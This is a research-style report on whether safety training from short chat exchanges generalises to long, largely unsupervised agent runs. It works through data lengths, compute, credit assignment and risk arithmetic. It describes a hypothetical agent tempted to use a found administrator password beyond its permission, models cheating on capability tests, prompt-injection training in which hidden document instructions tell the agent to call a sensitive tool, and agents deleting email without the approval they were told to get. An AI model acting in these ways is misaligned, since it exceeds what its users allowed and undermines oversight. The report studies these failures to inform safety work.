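# Short Safety Training and Long Agent Runs: Does Safe Behaviour Carry Over?

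## How long are safety-training examples, and how long do deployed agents run?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next. In the later stages of training, developers also teach it to behave safely, for instance by declining requests that would help someone do harm. Most public safety-training data consists of short exchanges, often one request and one reply. Companies then deploy the same models as agents, which can work on a task for hundreds of steps, most of which nobody checks. Whether safe behaviour learned from short exchanges carries over to long agent runs is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how much the two settings differ.

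Models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, including the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents or program output added along the way. Leading models of 2026 accept contexts of more than 800,000 tokens.

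An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools (to run a command or open a file, for example) and reading their results, with little or no human input between steps. A step is one action and its result, and a trajectory is the sequence of steps in one run. An episode is one training example or training run, from its starting prompt to its end, and the horizon is the number of steps in an episode or a deployment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and controls which text stays in the context. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish, though they consider it an open question how much each contributes to the ability to finish long tasks.

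### Where models learn safe behaviour

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training follows and usually has three parts.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T, the training minimizes

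−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. Each term depends on the text that came before it in that example. So if every prompt in the set is 50 tokens long, the model practises its safe replies only after prompts of 50 tokens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons instead of example replies. Annotators look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. They commonly assume that annotators prefer reply a to reply b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score highly. An episode in this stage is typically a single reply, even when it follows earlier conversation.

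The third part, reinforcement learning in task environments, does have long episodes. The model works as an agent in an isolated computer system, and a program scores the outcome, for example by running a test suite on the code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the usual explanation that this works so well for coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as is largely the case for safe conduct over a long run. This is one reason safety data stays short. A model may therefore have trained on many long trajectories, but few in which the reward depended on safety.

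Developers use two broad kinds of safety material in these stages. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with replies that decline them. Character-based training uses values, reasons and a described character that are meant to lead to safe actions. Both aim for a safe disposition, which is a tendency to act safely across situations.

### A refusal and a 300-step run

A typical refusal example is a single short exchange. In an invented one, the user writes, "My neighbour is away this week. How do I get past the lock on their back door without leaving marks?" The model is trained to reply, "I can't help with getting into someone else's home. If you have permission and have lost the key, a locksmith can let you in." Together, the two messages are fifty or sixty tokens long.

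The comparison case is a coding agent, also invented, though every part of the story is ordinary. A company asks it to move a billing service to a new version of its database and get all the tests passing. The agent reads code for the first 60 steps, then repeatedly edits files, runs the tests and reads the errors. By step 230 only one test still fails, because the agent's account lacks permission to change a certain table. At step 240 the agent searches the configuration files for a setting, and the results include an administrator's password that a developer left there. With the password, the agent could change the table and finish the job, but nobody has told it whether it may use the password. Most of the remaining 60 steps will build on what it does here.

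If each step adds about 1,700 tokens of commands, file contents and error messages, the agent has produced and read roughly 400,000 tokens by the time it faces this choice.

In the lock example, the danger is plain in the user's request, right before the model has to respond. The billing request is harmless, and the risk appears in the output of a search, as a means to something the user wants. A model that has learned only to recognize harmful requests would find none here. The coding run is out-of-distribution for such a model, meaning that it is unlike the training examples, so good training results do not guarantee good behaviour. The hoped-for result is length generalization, which means keeping a behaviour at context lengths or horizons longer than those in training.

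### The lengths of public safety sets

Two of the best-known public safety datasets look much like the lock example. Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) contains pairs of short conversations that differ in the model's reply, and records which version a crowdworker preferred. BeaverTails (2023) contains single questions with single answers, and labels the harmful answers. Judging by these formats, a question with its answer is roughly tens of tokens to the low hundreds, and a conversation of a few turns is some hundreds.

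Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used both sets as short-context comparisons for their own much longer set, *LongSafety*. The LongSafety training set has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each example consists of a long context, a question about it or after it, and a safe reply. Some examples pair a harmless context with a problematic question, while others contain harmful text in part or all of the context. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the set, they capped the length at 32,000 tokens, which is below the set's average.

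That is hundreds of times longer than a typical question and answer. But it is still one prompt and one reply, with no tools, so it has little in common with the coding run except length.

All three sets are public. The companies that build the leading models publish little about the lengths of their internal safety data, which may well include longer examples and agent trajectories. Outsiders can measure the gap only in public data, and the true gap could be smaller.

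### The lengths of deployed runs

Transcripts of coding agents now often exceed 500,000 tokens. In English prose, that many tokens is about 375,000 words, the length of four ordinary novels. It is also about twelve times the length of the average example in the LongSafety training set (Huang et al.) and roughly nine thousand times the length of the lock example. Tests of the models that monitor agents for dangerous actions rarely include transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens.

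An agent with a transcript that long may not have worked alone throughout. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. For Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic timed each turn from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. If each step takes an assumed ten seconds, a 45-minute turn contains 270 steps, close to the number in the billing example.

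So most use of this agent was short, and one turn in a thousand was long. Long transcripts probably often build up from many short turns. A second Anthropic analysis, of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is ample time for short turns to add up.

The 45-minute figure is probably low as a guide to agents in general. It covers interactive sessions with one product and is nearly a year old, and Anthropic noted at the time that some systems of cooperating agents already operated autonomously for hours. The figure also rose smoothly across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with new releases if capability alone were driving the rise. Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If that is right, runs can get longer without any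 new model.

The most quoted number about long agent work measures something else again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

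p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is the human time, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted to that agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half, so it works out to e^(a/b).

The estimates have risen quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, compared with about five hours for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. The 11.3-hour figure counts the model's attempts to cheat on the tests as failures. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours.

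In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

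A work week here measures a task's difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes. METR notes in its FAQ that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR also doesn't add up separate jobs. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although an agent that worked through them all in one context would produce an enormous transcript.

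The time-horizon scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time is robust, but calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

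The time horizons do support a claim about incentives. It makes sense to leave an agent unattended for a while if it can finish a week's worth of human work, but not if it fails after ten minutes.

### Four differences that "length" lumps together

The lock example and the billing run differ in length, but "length" covers several things that can vary separately. Chen and colleagues criticize research on agents in general for a similar ambiguity. They distinguish long context (how many tokens a model can attend to), long horizon (how many decisions a task requires) and long-term memory (whether information persists across steps or sessions), and point out that any of them can occur without the others. For safety, a slightly different, four-part division is useful.

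The first is more tokens. An experimenter can increase the number of tokens alone by padding the prompt, which means adding extra text while keeping the task the same. If the experimenter puts a novel before the question about the neighbour's lock, the model still faces one request and gives one reply.

The number of decisions matters separately from context length, because each step is another chance to go wrong, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change during the run. A run with many decisions also doesn't require a long context. A harness can summarize or discard old steps, so that the agent at step 240 sees only a few thousand tokens. The risk is that the agent may then see only a paraphrase of an instruction from step 1.

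Agents also differ from chat models in using tools. A chat model produces text that a person can choose to act on, while an agent can delete a file or send an email itself. Much of what an agent reads also comes from files and programs, and the user may never have seen it. A test can involve tool use and still be short, with one instruction and one tool call.

The last difference is that agents get less human input. In a conversation of a hundred turns, a person reads every reply and can object, whereas nobody may look at the billing run until step 300. Anthropic's data suggests that real deployments lie in between. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, and Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as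 the number of steps grows. These shares are rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could see only individual calls. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were apparently still watching.

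The settings that researchers test combine these differences in various ways:

| Setting | Many tokens | Many decisions | Tool use | Little human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful request, one refusal | no | no | no | no |
| The same request with padding | yes | no | no | no |
| A chat of a hundred turns | usually | yes | no | no |
| One instruction, one tool call | no | no | yes | no |
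| A 300-step run with old steps summarized | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A 300-step run with its full history | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If a model still refuses after 400,000 tokens of padding, it has passed a test of only the first difference. If an agent uses the password at step 240, the transcript alone will not show which of the four differences was responsible. To find out, someone would have to rerun the scene with one of them changed, for example by giving a fresh agent the same search result at step 3.

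## Why does safety training data stay short?

Developers publish little about why their safety examples are short, so most of the explanation has to come from the difficulty of making and training on long ones. Technical reports document some of these difficulties, though usually for coding or search rather than safety. Others are inferences from arithmetic. For large developers, limited computing power is probably one of the weaker causes, though it is the most obvious.

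### Reading and grading

The average example in the LongSafety training set (Huang et al.) is 40,900 tokens, or about 30,000 words, which takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The lock example takes about ten seconds. Reading all 17,000 LongSafety examples once would take 34,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work.

Huang and colleagues built their dataset with automated pipelines, and two PhD students checked a random 350 examples, about 2% of the total, for whether the question and answer fitted the context. Reading every word of even this sample would take each student 700 hours. The students agreed well overall, but least on examples with harmful text in only part of the context, perhaps because a reader has to find it first.

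Comparing agent runs would take even longer. Two replies to one long prompt share their context, so an annotator reads it only once, but two runs of the billing job would soon diverge, and the annotator would have to read both. At 400,000 tokens each, that would take 40 hours, a full working week, to produce a single preference label.

An annotator may have to read the whole run because there may be no single suspicious step to find. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence of risk in long runs as sparse, delayed and spread across steps that each look safe. For instance, an agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder for a test, then make that folder public 200 steps later. Neither step looks alarming on its own.

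The reading times are arithmetic, and the idea that they help keep safety data short is an inference. Language models can read faster than people, but leading models of early 2026 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. If a developer uses such a model to pick training examples, each miss can add an unsafe run to the set as an example of good behaviour. This is also an inference, because the tests covered monitoring, not choosing training data.

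Purpose-built detectors may do better. Hong and colleagues trained one to compress a whole run into a small set of internal signals, which it uses while reading the full text. On the LongSafety benchmark (Lu et al.), its safety rate fell from 79% to 76% as the context grew, while another detector with a running memory fell from 78% to 55%.

### Computing power

Most language models use attention, a mechanism that relates each token to itself and the tokens before it. In full attention, a text of n tokens has n(n+1)/2 pairs to process. A 400-token text has 80,200 pairs, while a 40,000-token text, which is 100 times as long, has 800,020,000, or about 10,000 times as many.

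The total cost rises much less than that, because attention is only part of the work. A rough count of the operations needed to process the token at position t is

2N + 4Ldt

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), L the number of layers and d the width of each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, has about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The first term is then 16 billion operations for every token. The second averages 0.1 billion over a 400-token text and 10.5 billion over a 40,000-token text. So the long example costs about 165 times as much as the short one. For a 400,000-token transcript the factor is about 7,500.

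Longer examples cost more to train on but may give the developer no more training signal. Fine-tuning trains only on the reply, so a 100-token refusal provides 100 tokens of training signal whether it follows a sentence or a novel. Short examples are therefore much better value if they teach the same thing as long ones.

Still, safety data is such a small part of training that a large developer has the resources to make the examples longer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes about 135,000 safety examples. The first stage of fine-tuning used 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens, each packed with many separate examples, or about 60 billion tokens in total. If the safety examples were as long as the average in the LongSafety training set (Huang et al.), they would total 5.5 billion tokens, or 9% of that stage.

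Newer designs also reduce the computation that long contexts need. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses compressed and sparse attention to support contexts of a million tokens. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) combine attention with Mamba layers, whose computation grows in proportion to length rather than to its square. Limited computing power therefore explains short safety data better for older datasets and small research groups than for the large developers of 2026.

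Time is a harder problem to solve in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce each run and wait for its tools. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a late stage of training in which specialist "teacher" models scored the main model's output token by token. Mixing full agent runs with reasoning problems made this stage very inefficient, because some runs took far longer than others. NVIDIA therefore had the model produce a single turn instead of a whole run for most agent tasks. Here a developer clearly shortened agent training to save time, although the training was aimed at capability rather than safety.

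### One verdict on 500 steps

Suppose a trainer scores a 500-step run once, at the end, as safe or unsafe. An unsafe score doesn't show which step caused it. Tracing an outcome back to particular actions is known as the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts a typical episode of reinforcement learning from human feedback at about 500 tokens. Agent runs span 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

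One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. Run i receives the value

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / s

where Rᵢ is the run's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes every token in a run more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

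Suppose an agent does the same 500-step job 16 times. In one run it uses a password it shouldn't and scores 0, and the other 15 runs score 1. The bad run gets a value of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. The −3.87 applies equally to the password step and the 499 harmless steps around it.

For steps that all 16 runs share, the pushes cancel, because the fifteen pushes of 0.26 offset the one opposite push of about 3.87. Chen and colleagues similarly report that comparing runs within a group makes GRPO implicitly assign some credit to individual steps. But long runs rarely share all their steps. If the agent in the bad run also made an unusually careful backup, the backup gets the full penalty too. These errors average out over enough runs, so one-verdict training can work in principle, but it needs many long runs.

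The direct remedy is to label individual steps instead of whole runs. The best-known example, a mathematical reasoning project, needed 800,000 human step labels. Chen and colleagues say that labelling on this scale for each task isn't feasible in any agent setting.

Another remedy is to return to the moment before a step, try a different action and compare how the runs end. Zhang proves that the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if the trainer restores the exact state and keeps later conditions the same. Zhang also shows that a text log alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, because something outside the log may have decided the outcome. So the trainer has to save and restore the whole environment, including files and databases.

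*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the final reward for coding agents sometimes wrongly rewards or penalizes a run. NVIDIA's partial fixes included ignoring unfinished runs and penalizing malformed tool calls at the exact tokens where they occurred. A program can spot a malformed call, but misuse of a password is harder to identify automatically because permission to use it can depend on an instruction from 200 steps earlier.

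Credit assignment probably also keeps safety data short, though this is an inference. In a one-reply episode, only one decision could have caused a bad result.

### Environments and rare failures

A refusal example needs only text, while the billing run needs a working code base, a database with realistic permissions, a test suite and a password the agent could misuse. Developers have documented how much work such environments take for ordinary coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes about 3,000 tasks in which NVIDIA told the agent not to run unit tests, so that its engineers didn't have to support a separate container (an isolated environment with the right software) for each task. This also made the training examples shorter, because the agent made fewer tool calls and received fewer long test outputs.

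*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) says that high-quality training data for command-line agents is scarce, even when that data has no safety element. It also argues that short trajectories can teach an agent to operate a terminal but not to complete long tasks on its own.

Safety training sets built from agent interactions can be very small. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trains agents on tasks in which the danger builds up over several turns. It started with 70 file-system tasks and held out 15 for testing. Running the other 55 produced 78 usable moments just before the agent's next action, from 43 tasks. In two of those moments the harm had already happened, which left 76.

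Natural failures late in a run are probably even rarer. Suppose an agent misuses a password in one run out of 1,000. A developer who wants 1,000 real examples would need a million runs, or 400 billion tokens if each run is as long as the billing job. Such rare failures also make reinforcement learning difficult. In a group of 16 runs, the chance of at least one misuse is about 1.6%. In groups with no misuse, the safety scores are identical, so every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing about passwords. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, because too few failure rates for long deployments have been published to replace it.

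*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a project on detecting risky agent behaviour, found that some types of risk occur naturally much more often than others. A few frequent patterns would dominate training on the raw data, so the project's developers had to rebalance the data.

### Prompts inherited from chat

Developers built their first safety datasets for chatbots, whose output was a single reply. Many later datasets reuse prompts from the early ones, and this reuse is unusually easy to trace in NVIDIA's reports.

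*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) took 4,000 safety examples from the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, with prompts from four collections of unsafe requests and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). *Nemotron 3 Super* kept the core prompts from the same four collections and added new ones, including more jailbreaks and tests for needless refusals. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* kept the resulting 45,000 examples and added translations into six languages, for a total of 135,000. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used largely the same blend, with additions on demographic bias and on information about weapons of mass destruction that also has legitimate uses.

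Each step makes sense because the prompts already exist and developers know how models respond to them. The set grew to cover more languages and topics, but none of the reports describes an effort to make the examples longer.

Researchers also keep reusing WildJailbreak, a 2024 collection of single requests, some harmful and some benign, phrased directly or as jailbreaks. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used its harmful prompts for reinforcement learning, with eight replies to each. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (November 2026) trained models on about 6,000 of its prompts.

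### What developers disclose about length

The last of these papers is unusual in giving a length. Its experiments limited outputs to 1,024 tokens in nearly all cases, and to 2,048 in one where the model reasoned before answering. NVIDIA publishes much more about its training than most developers, but its three main reports of 2026 don't state how long the safety examples are, though they give lengths for other material.

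| Report | Safety examples | Length of safety examples | Lengths given for other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | single prompts with a short reasoning trace and a reply | not stated | long-context examples up to 512,000 tokens |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | about 135,000 in seven languages | not stated | coding runs up to 192,000 generated tokens and 200 turns |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | largely the same blend, with additions | not stated | agent runs up to two hours |
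| *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* | about 6,000 single requests | outputs up to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 with reasoning | none |

The safety examples in NVIDIA's reports are probably short, judging by the sources of the prompts and the developers' request for concise reasoning. But for mathematics and science, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes removing reasoning answers under 5,000 tokens so that training would focus on well-developed reasoning. NVIDIA clearly trains on long examples when it expects them to improve a capability.

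Outsiders could measure how long safety examples are by counting the tokens in released training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) states that NVIDIA releases most of its training data, which would include at least some of the inherited safety examples. Anthropic, which develops closed models, has said that the safety mix for its Claude 4 models was nearly all chat, but that statement does not include token counts.

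NVIDIA's newer safety training does include tools. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained a specialist model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. In training, the user makes a harmless request, and the agent calls a tool to fetch a document, such as a résumé or a support ticket. The document contains a hidden instruction to use a second, sensitive tool. A program then checks whether the agent called that tool with the attacker's settings.

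This check avoids most of the grading trouble, since nobody has to read a transcript and the forbidden action is known in advance. However, the tasks seem to need only a few steps, so they add tool use to safety training without adding much length.

### The case for keeping it short

If a model that learns to refuse in short exchanges also behaves well in long runs, then long safety data is mostly unnecessary. A hundred 400-token examples use as many tokens as one 40,000-token example, and people can check all of them in a couple of hours. The hundred can cover a hundred kinds of harm, in different languages and phrasings, and this variety may do more than length to give a model a safe disposition.

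The argument depends on whether safe behaviour learned from short examples carries over to long runs, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Huang and colleagues got less improvement on long inputs when they trained on shortened examples than when they used the full ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that refusal training from chat carried over only partly to actions with tools. The models handled openly harmful requests well but did worse when a request sounded innocent, arrived in untrusted material or escalated in small steps. The report attributes this to the models recognizing risky words rather than risky meanings, and advises against running them as unattended agents.

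But those failures involve disguise and tool use at least as much as length. Short examples with tools might fix some of them, so K2-Horizon is better evidence for changing what safety data contains than for making it longer.

Long examples have also become easier to produce, because developers can now generate them. AgentDoG 1.5 samples a type of risk and sketches a run around it. A model then expands the sketch into a full trajectory with user messages, tool calls and results, and a second model checks whether the steps are plausible and match the risk label. *JANUS* (2026) similarly uses one model as the agent, another to simulate its environment and a third to filter the results. For capability training, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* fully automates the production of long runs.

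Planting the risk solves much of the labelling problem, because the developer already knows what kind of danger the run contains. Developers also don't have to wait for rare failures to occur. But the checkers are still language models and may miss things in long text. A planted danger may also be easier to notice than one that arises by accident during real work.

JANUS and AgentDoG 1.5 use their trajectories mainly to train models that detect danger, rather than to train the agents. A better monitor can stop a bad action, but it doesn't change what the agent tends to do late in a long run. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* does train the agent, and it reuses short-context behaviour to do so. It collapses each multi-turn task into a single view, samples eight responses from the original model and uses them to build the safe targets for the longer conversation. If that approach scales beyond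 76 examples, developers could produce longer safety data from what their models already do well in short exchanges.

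## Why might a model that is safe in short episodes be unsafe in long ones?

The case for short safety data assumes that safe behaviour carries over to long runs, but there are several reasons it might not. A long run gives an agent many more chances to do something unsafe, and short tests reveal little about the later ones. By then the agent is also reading histories unlike anything in its safety training. Short examples can teach a rule that works only in short exchanges, and training on long tasks mainly rewards the agent for finishing them. Each of these points could hold without the others, so answering one may not answer the rest. Even together, they are only reasons to think that a model with a clean record in short episodes might fail in a long run.

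### More steps, more chances

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of acting unsafely at every step, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of at least one unsafe action in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 0.5% over 5 steps and 39% over 500. The agent is no worse at step 500 than at step 1, but the longer run contains a hundred times as many opportunities.

The risk of failure at each step may also grow during the run. If it is 0.001 × (1 + t/100) at step t, it reaches 0.2% at step 100 and 0.6% at step 500, and the chance of at least one failure over 500 steps is about 83%. Over the first five steps, that chance is only 0.51%, compared with 0.50% for an agent whose risk stays at 0.1% per step. Each agent would fail about five times in 1,000 five-step tests, and it would take roughly a million tests to tell them apart.

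Even a perfect record on short tests can't rule out frequent failures in long runs. An agent that gets through 1,000 five-step episodes without a failure has taken 5,000 safe steps. If the risk per step is a constant p, the largest value consistent with this record at the usual 95% confidence level is the solution of (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 0.06%. At that rate, about 26% of 500-step runs would include an unsafe action, though the true figure may be far lower.

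To bring that 26% down to 1%, a tester needs about 150,000 safe steps, from either 30,000 five-step episodes or 300 runs of 500 steps. The long runs test late steps directly, but the short episodes support the 1% figure only if step 400 is as safe as step 4. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting how often any violation occurs per episode and the number of steps before the first one. An agent with a good per-step average can still have rare, catastrophic runs.

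### When steps depend on each other

Steps in a real run share a task and a history, so their risks are not independent, and the total risk over the run can be much smaller than if they were. Suppose 99 tasks in 100 carry no risk, while in the remaining one the agent has a 10% chance of acting unsafely at each step. The average risk at the first step is still 0.1%, but the total over 500 steps is only 1%, because failures are confined to one task in a hundred.

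| Risk at each step | Total over 5 steps | Total over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 0.50% | 39% |
| 0.1% at the start, rising to 0.6% | 0.51% | 83% |
| 0.1% at the start, halving every 100 steps | 0.49% | 13% |
| 10% in one task out of 100, zero in the rest | 0.41% | 1% |

In 1,000 five-step tests, each of the four agents would fail four or five times. No one could therefore forecast the 39% figure from short tests alone, and it serves here only as an illustration.

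Risk can build up even when the opportunities for a violation are not independent. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, consider the risk at each opportunity, given everything that has happened so far. If this risk never falls below some value ε while the run is still safe, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if the lower limit shrinks over time, eventual failure is certain as long as the limits add up to infinity, as they do for 0.001, 0.001/2, 0.001/3 and so on. This result does not apply to the agent whose risk halves every 100 steps, because its risks add up to only about 0.14. Even in an endless run, that agent would fail only about 13% of the time.

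The n in this result counts opportunities for a violation, which may be much rarer than steps. In most steps of the billing run, the agent reads code or runs tests, and perhaps ten steps give it a chance to do something dangerous. At 0.1% per opportunity, the chance of at least one violation is then about 1%, not 39%. Short safety tests are designed to contain many temptations, so it would be a mistake to apply their failure rate to every step of an ordinary job.

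Most of the data on how risk changes during a run concerns unfinished tasks, not unsafe actions. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under a constant risk, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time. In 2026 Ord instead concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

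*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that the risk of failure falls during a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the overall risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. It is more informative to compare repeated runs of a short task with single runs of a longer one. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is less likely to succeed at the two-hour task than to succeed twice at the one-hour task.

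With this comparison, Zhao found no evidence of falling risk in any model, and signs of rising risk in all five leading models in METR's older data. The newer data is less clear, because the signs of rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To settle this, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths.

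Zhao also cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with roughly 60% if the attempts were independent. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, as in the last row of the table, though less extremely.

Unsafe actions could follow a different pattern, because an agent can fix a bug it introduced 50 steps earlier but can't take back a leaked password. Whether an action is safe also depends on circumstances that change during a run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models a run as a chain of states, in which the next state depends only on the current one and a violation is a state that the run can't leave. It found points of no return in some kinds of task but not others, and more drift towards violations in communication and data handling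 than in technical work. This suggests that risk depends more on what the agent has already seen and done than on the number of steps.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues separates the effect of a long history from the effect of not repeating a rule. In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Later the user asks it to resume the job. The experiment varied whether the history between the two requests was short or long, and whether the second request repeated the rule. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases when the history was long and the rule wasn't repeated, compared with 1.0% in each of the other three conditions. The four other models that the team tested through online services broke the rule in 9% to 10% of cases when the history was long and the rule wasn't repeated.

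GPT-5.5's behaviour worsened only a little when it had a long history but had recently seen the rule, or when the rule was left out but the history was short. The results show a higher risk after a long history, but they don't show the risk rising steadily with each step. Developers can also stop an agent's bad choices from causing harm. When Shen and colleagues reminded GPT-5.5 of the relevant rules and had a program check its actions before they took effect, they saw no violations.

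### Histories unlike those in training

At each step, an agent chooses an action based on its history, meaning everything in its context at that moment. Let P be the distribution of histories in safety training (how often each one occurs) and Q the distribution in deployment. Let ℓ(h) be the model's chance of acting unsafely after history h. Safety training lowers the average of ℓ over P, but the risk in deployment is the average over Q. A standard bound connects them:

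E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + d(P, Q)

E_P and E_Q are the two averages, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of histories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the average risk is 0.1% in training and d is 0.05, the deployed risk is at most 5.1%. If d is 1, the bound is 100.1%, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 100%.

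The lock example and the late steps of the billing run are cases of this last kind. Every history late in the billing run is longer than 100,000 tokens, and training on short exchanges never includes histories that long. The distance is therefore 1, so good results in training give no guarantee about behaviour late in the run. This is what it means, formally, for long runs to be out-of-distribution.

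But an empty bound is not evidence of failure. The bound has to hold for every possible model, including one that behaves perfectly on the training histories and terribly on all others. It is also empty in cases where nobody expects trouble. For example, requests about breaking into houses don't overlap with requests about breaking into garden sheds, but a model trained to refuse the first will probably refuse the second too. To show that length is a problem, we need a reason to think that it affects the model's behaviour more than the change from house to shed does.

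A model may in fact represent harm in a way that doesn't depend on position. Suppose its decision to refuse depends only on certain internal features φ(h), such as whether someone is asking for help with a crime. If those features also determine which actions are unsafe, the bound becomes

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + d(φ(P), φ(Q))

where φ(P) and φ(Q) are the distributions of the features instead of the full texts. These can be close even when the texts have nothing in common. If a long run ends with a plainly harmful request, the relevant features may be almost the same as in a short chat, and the refusal should carry over.

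This reply is less convincing in the password case, because a feature that detects criminal requests won't help there. The agent needs to keep track of permissions over hundreds of steps, and a short refusal example gives it no practice at that.

The model has also seen long texts in training, since pretraining data includes books and large code bases, and capability training includes long agent runs, such as NVIDIA's coding runs. It can therefore learn to read and work with long histories without any long safety examples, but it may lack practice in acting safely when its history is long. Models often combine skills that they learned separately, so it might combine safe behaviour with its ability to handle long histories without further training, but the bound does not guarantee that it will.

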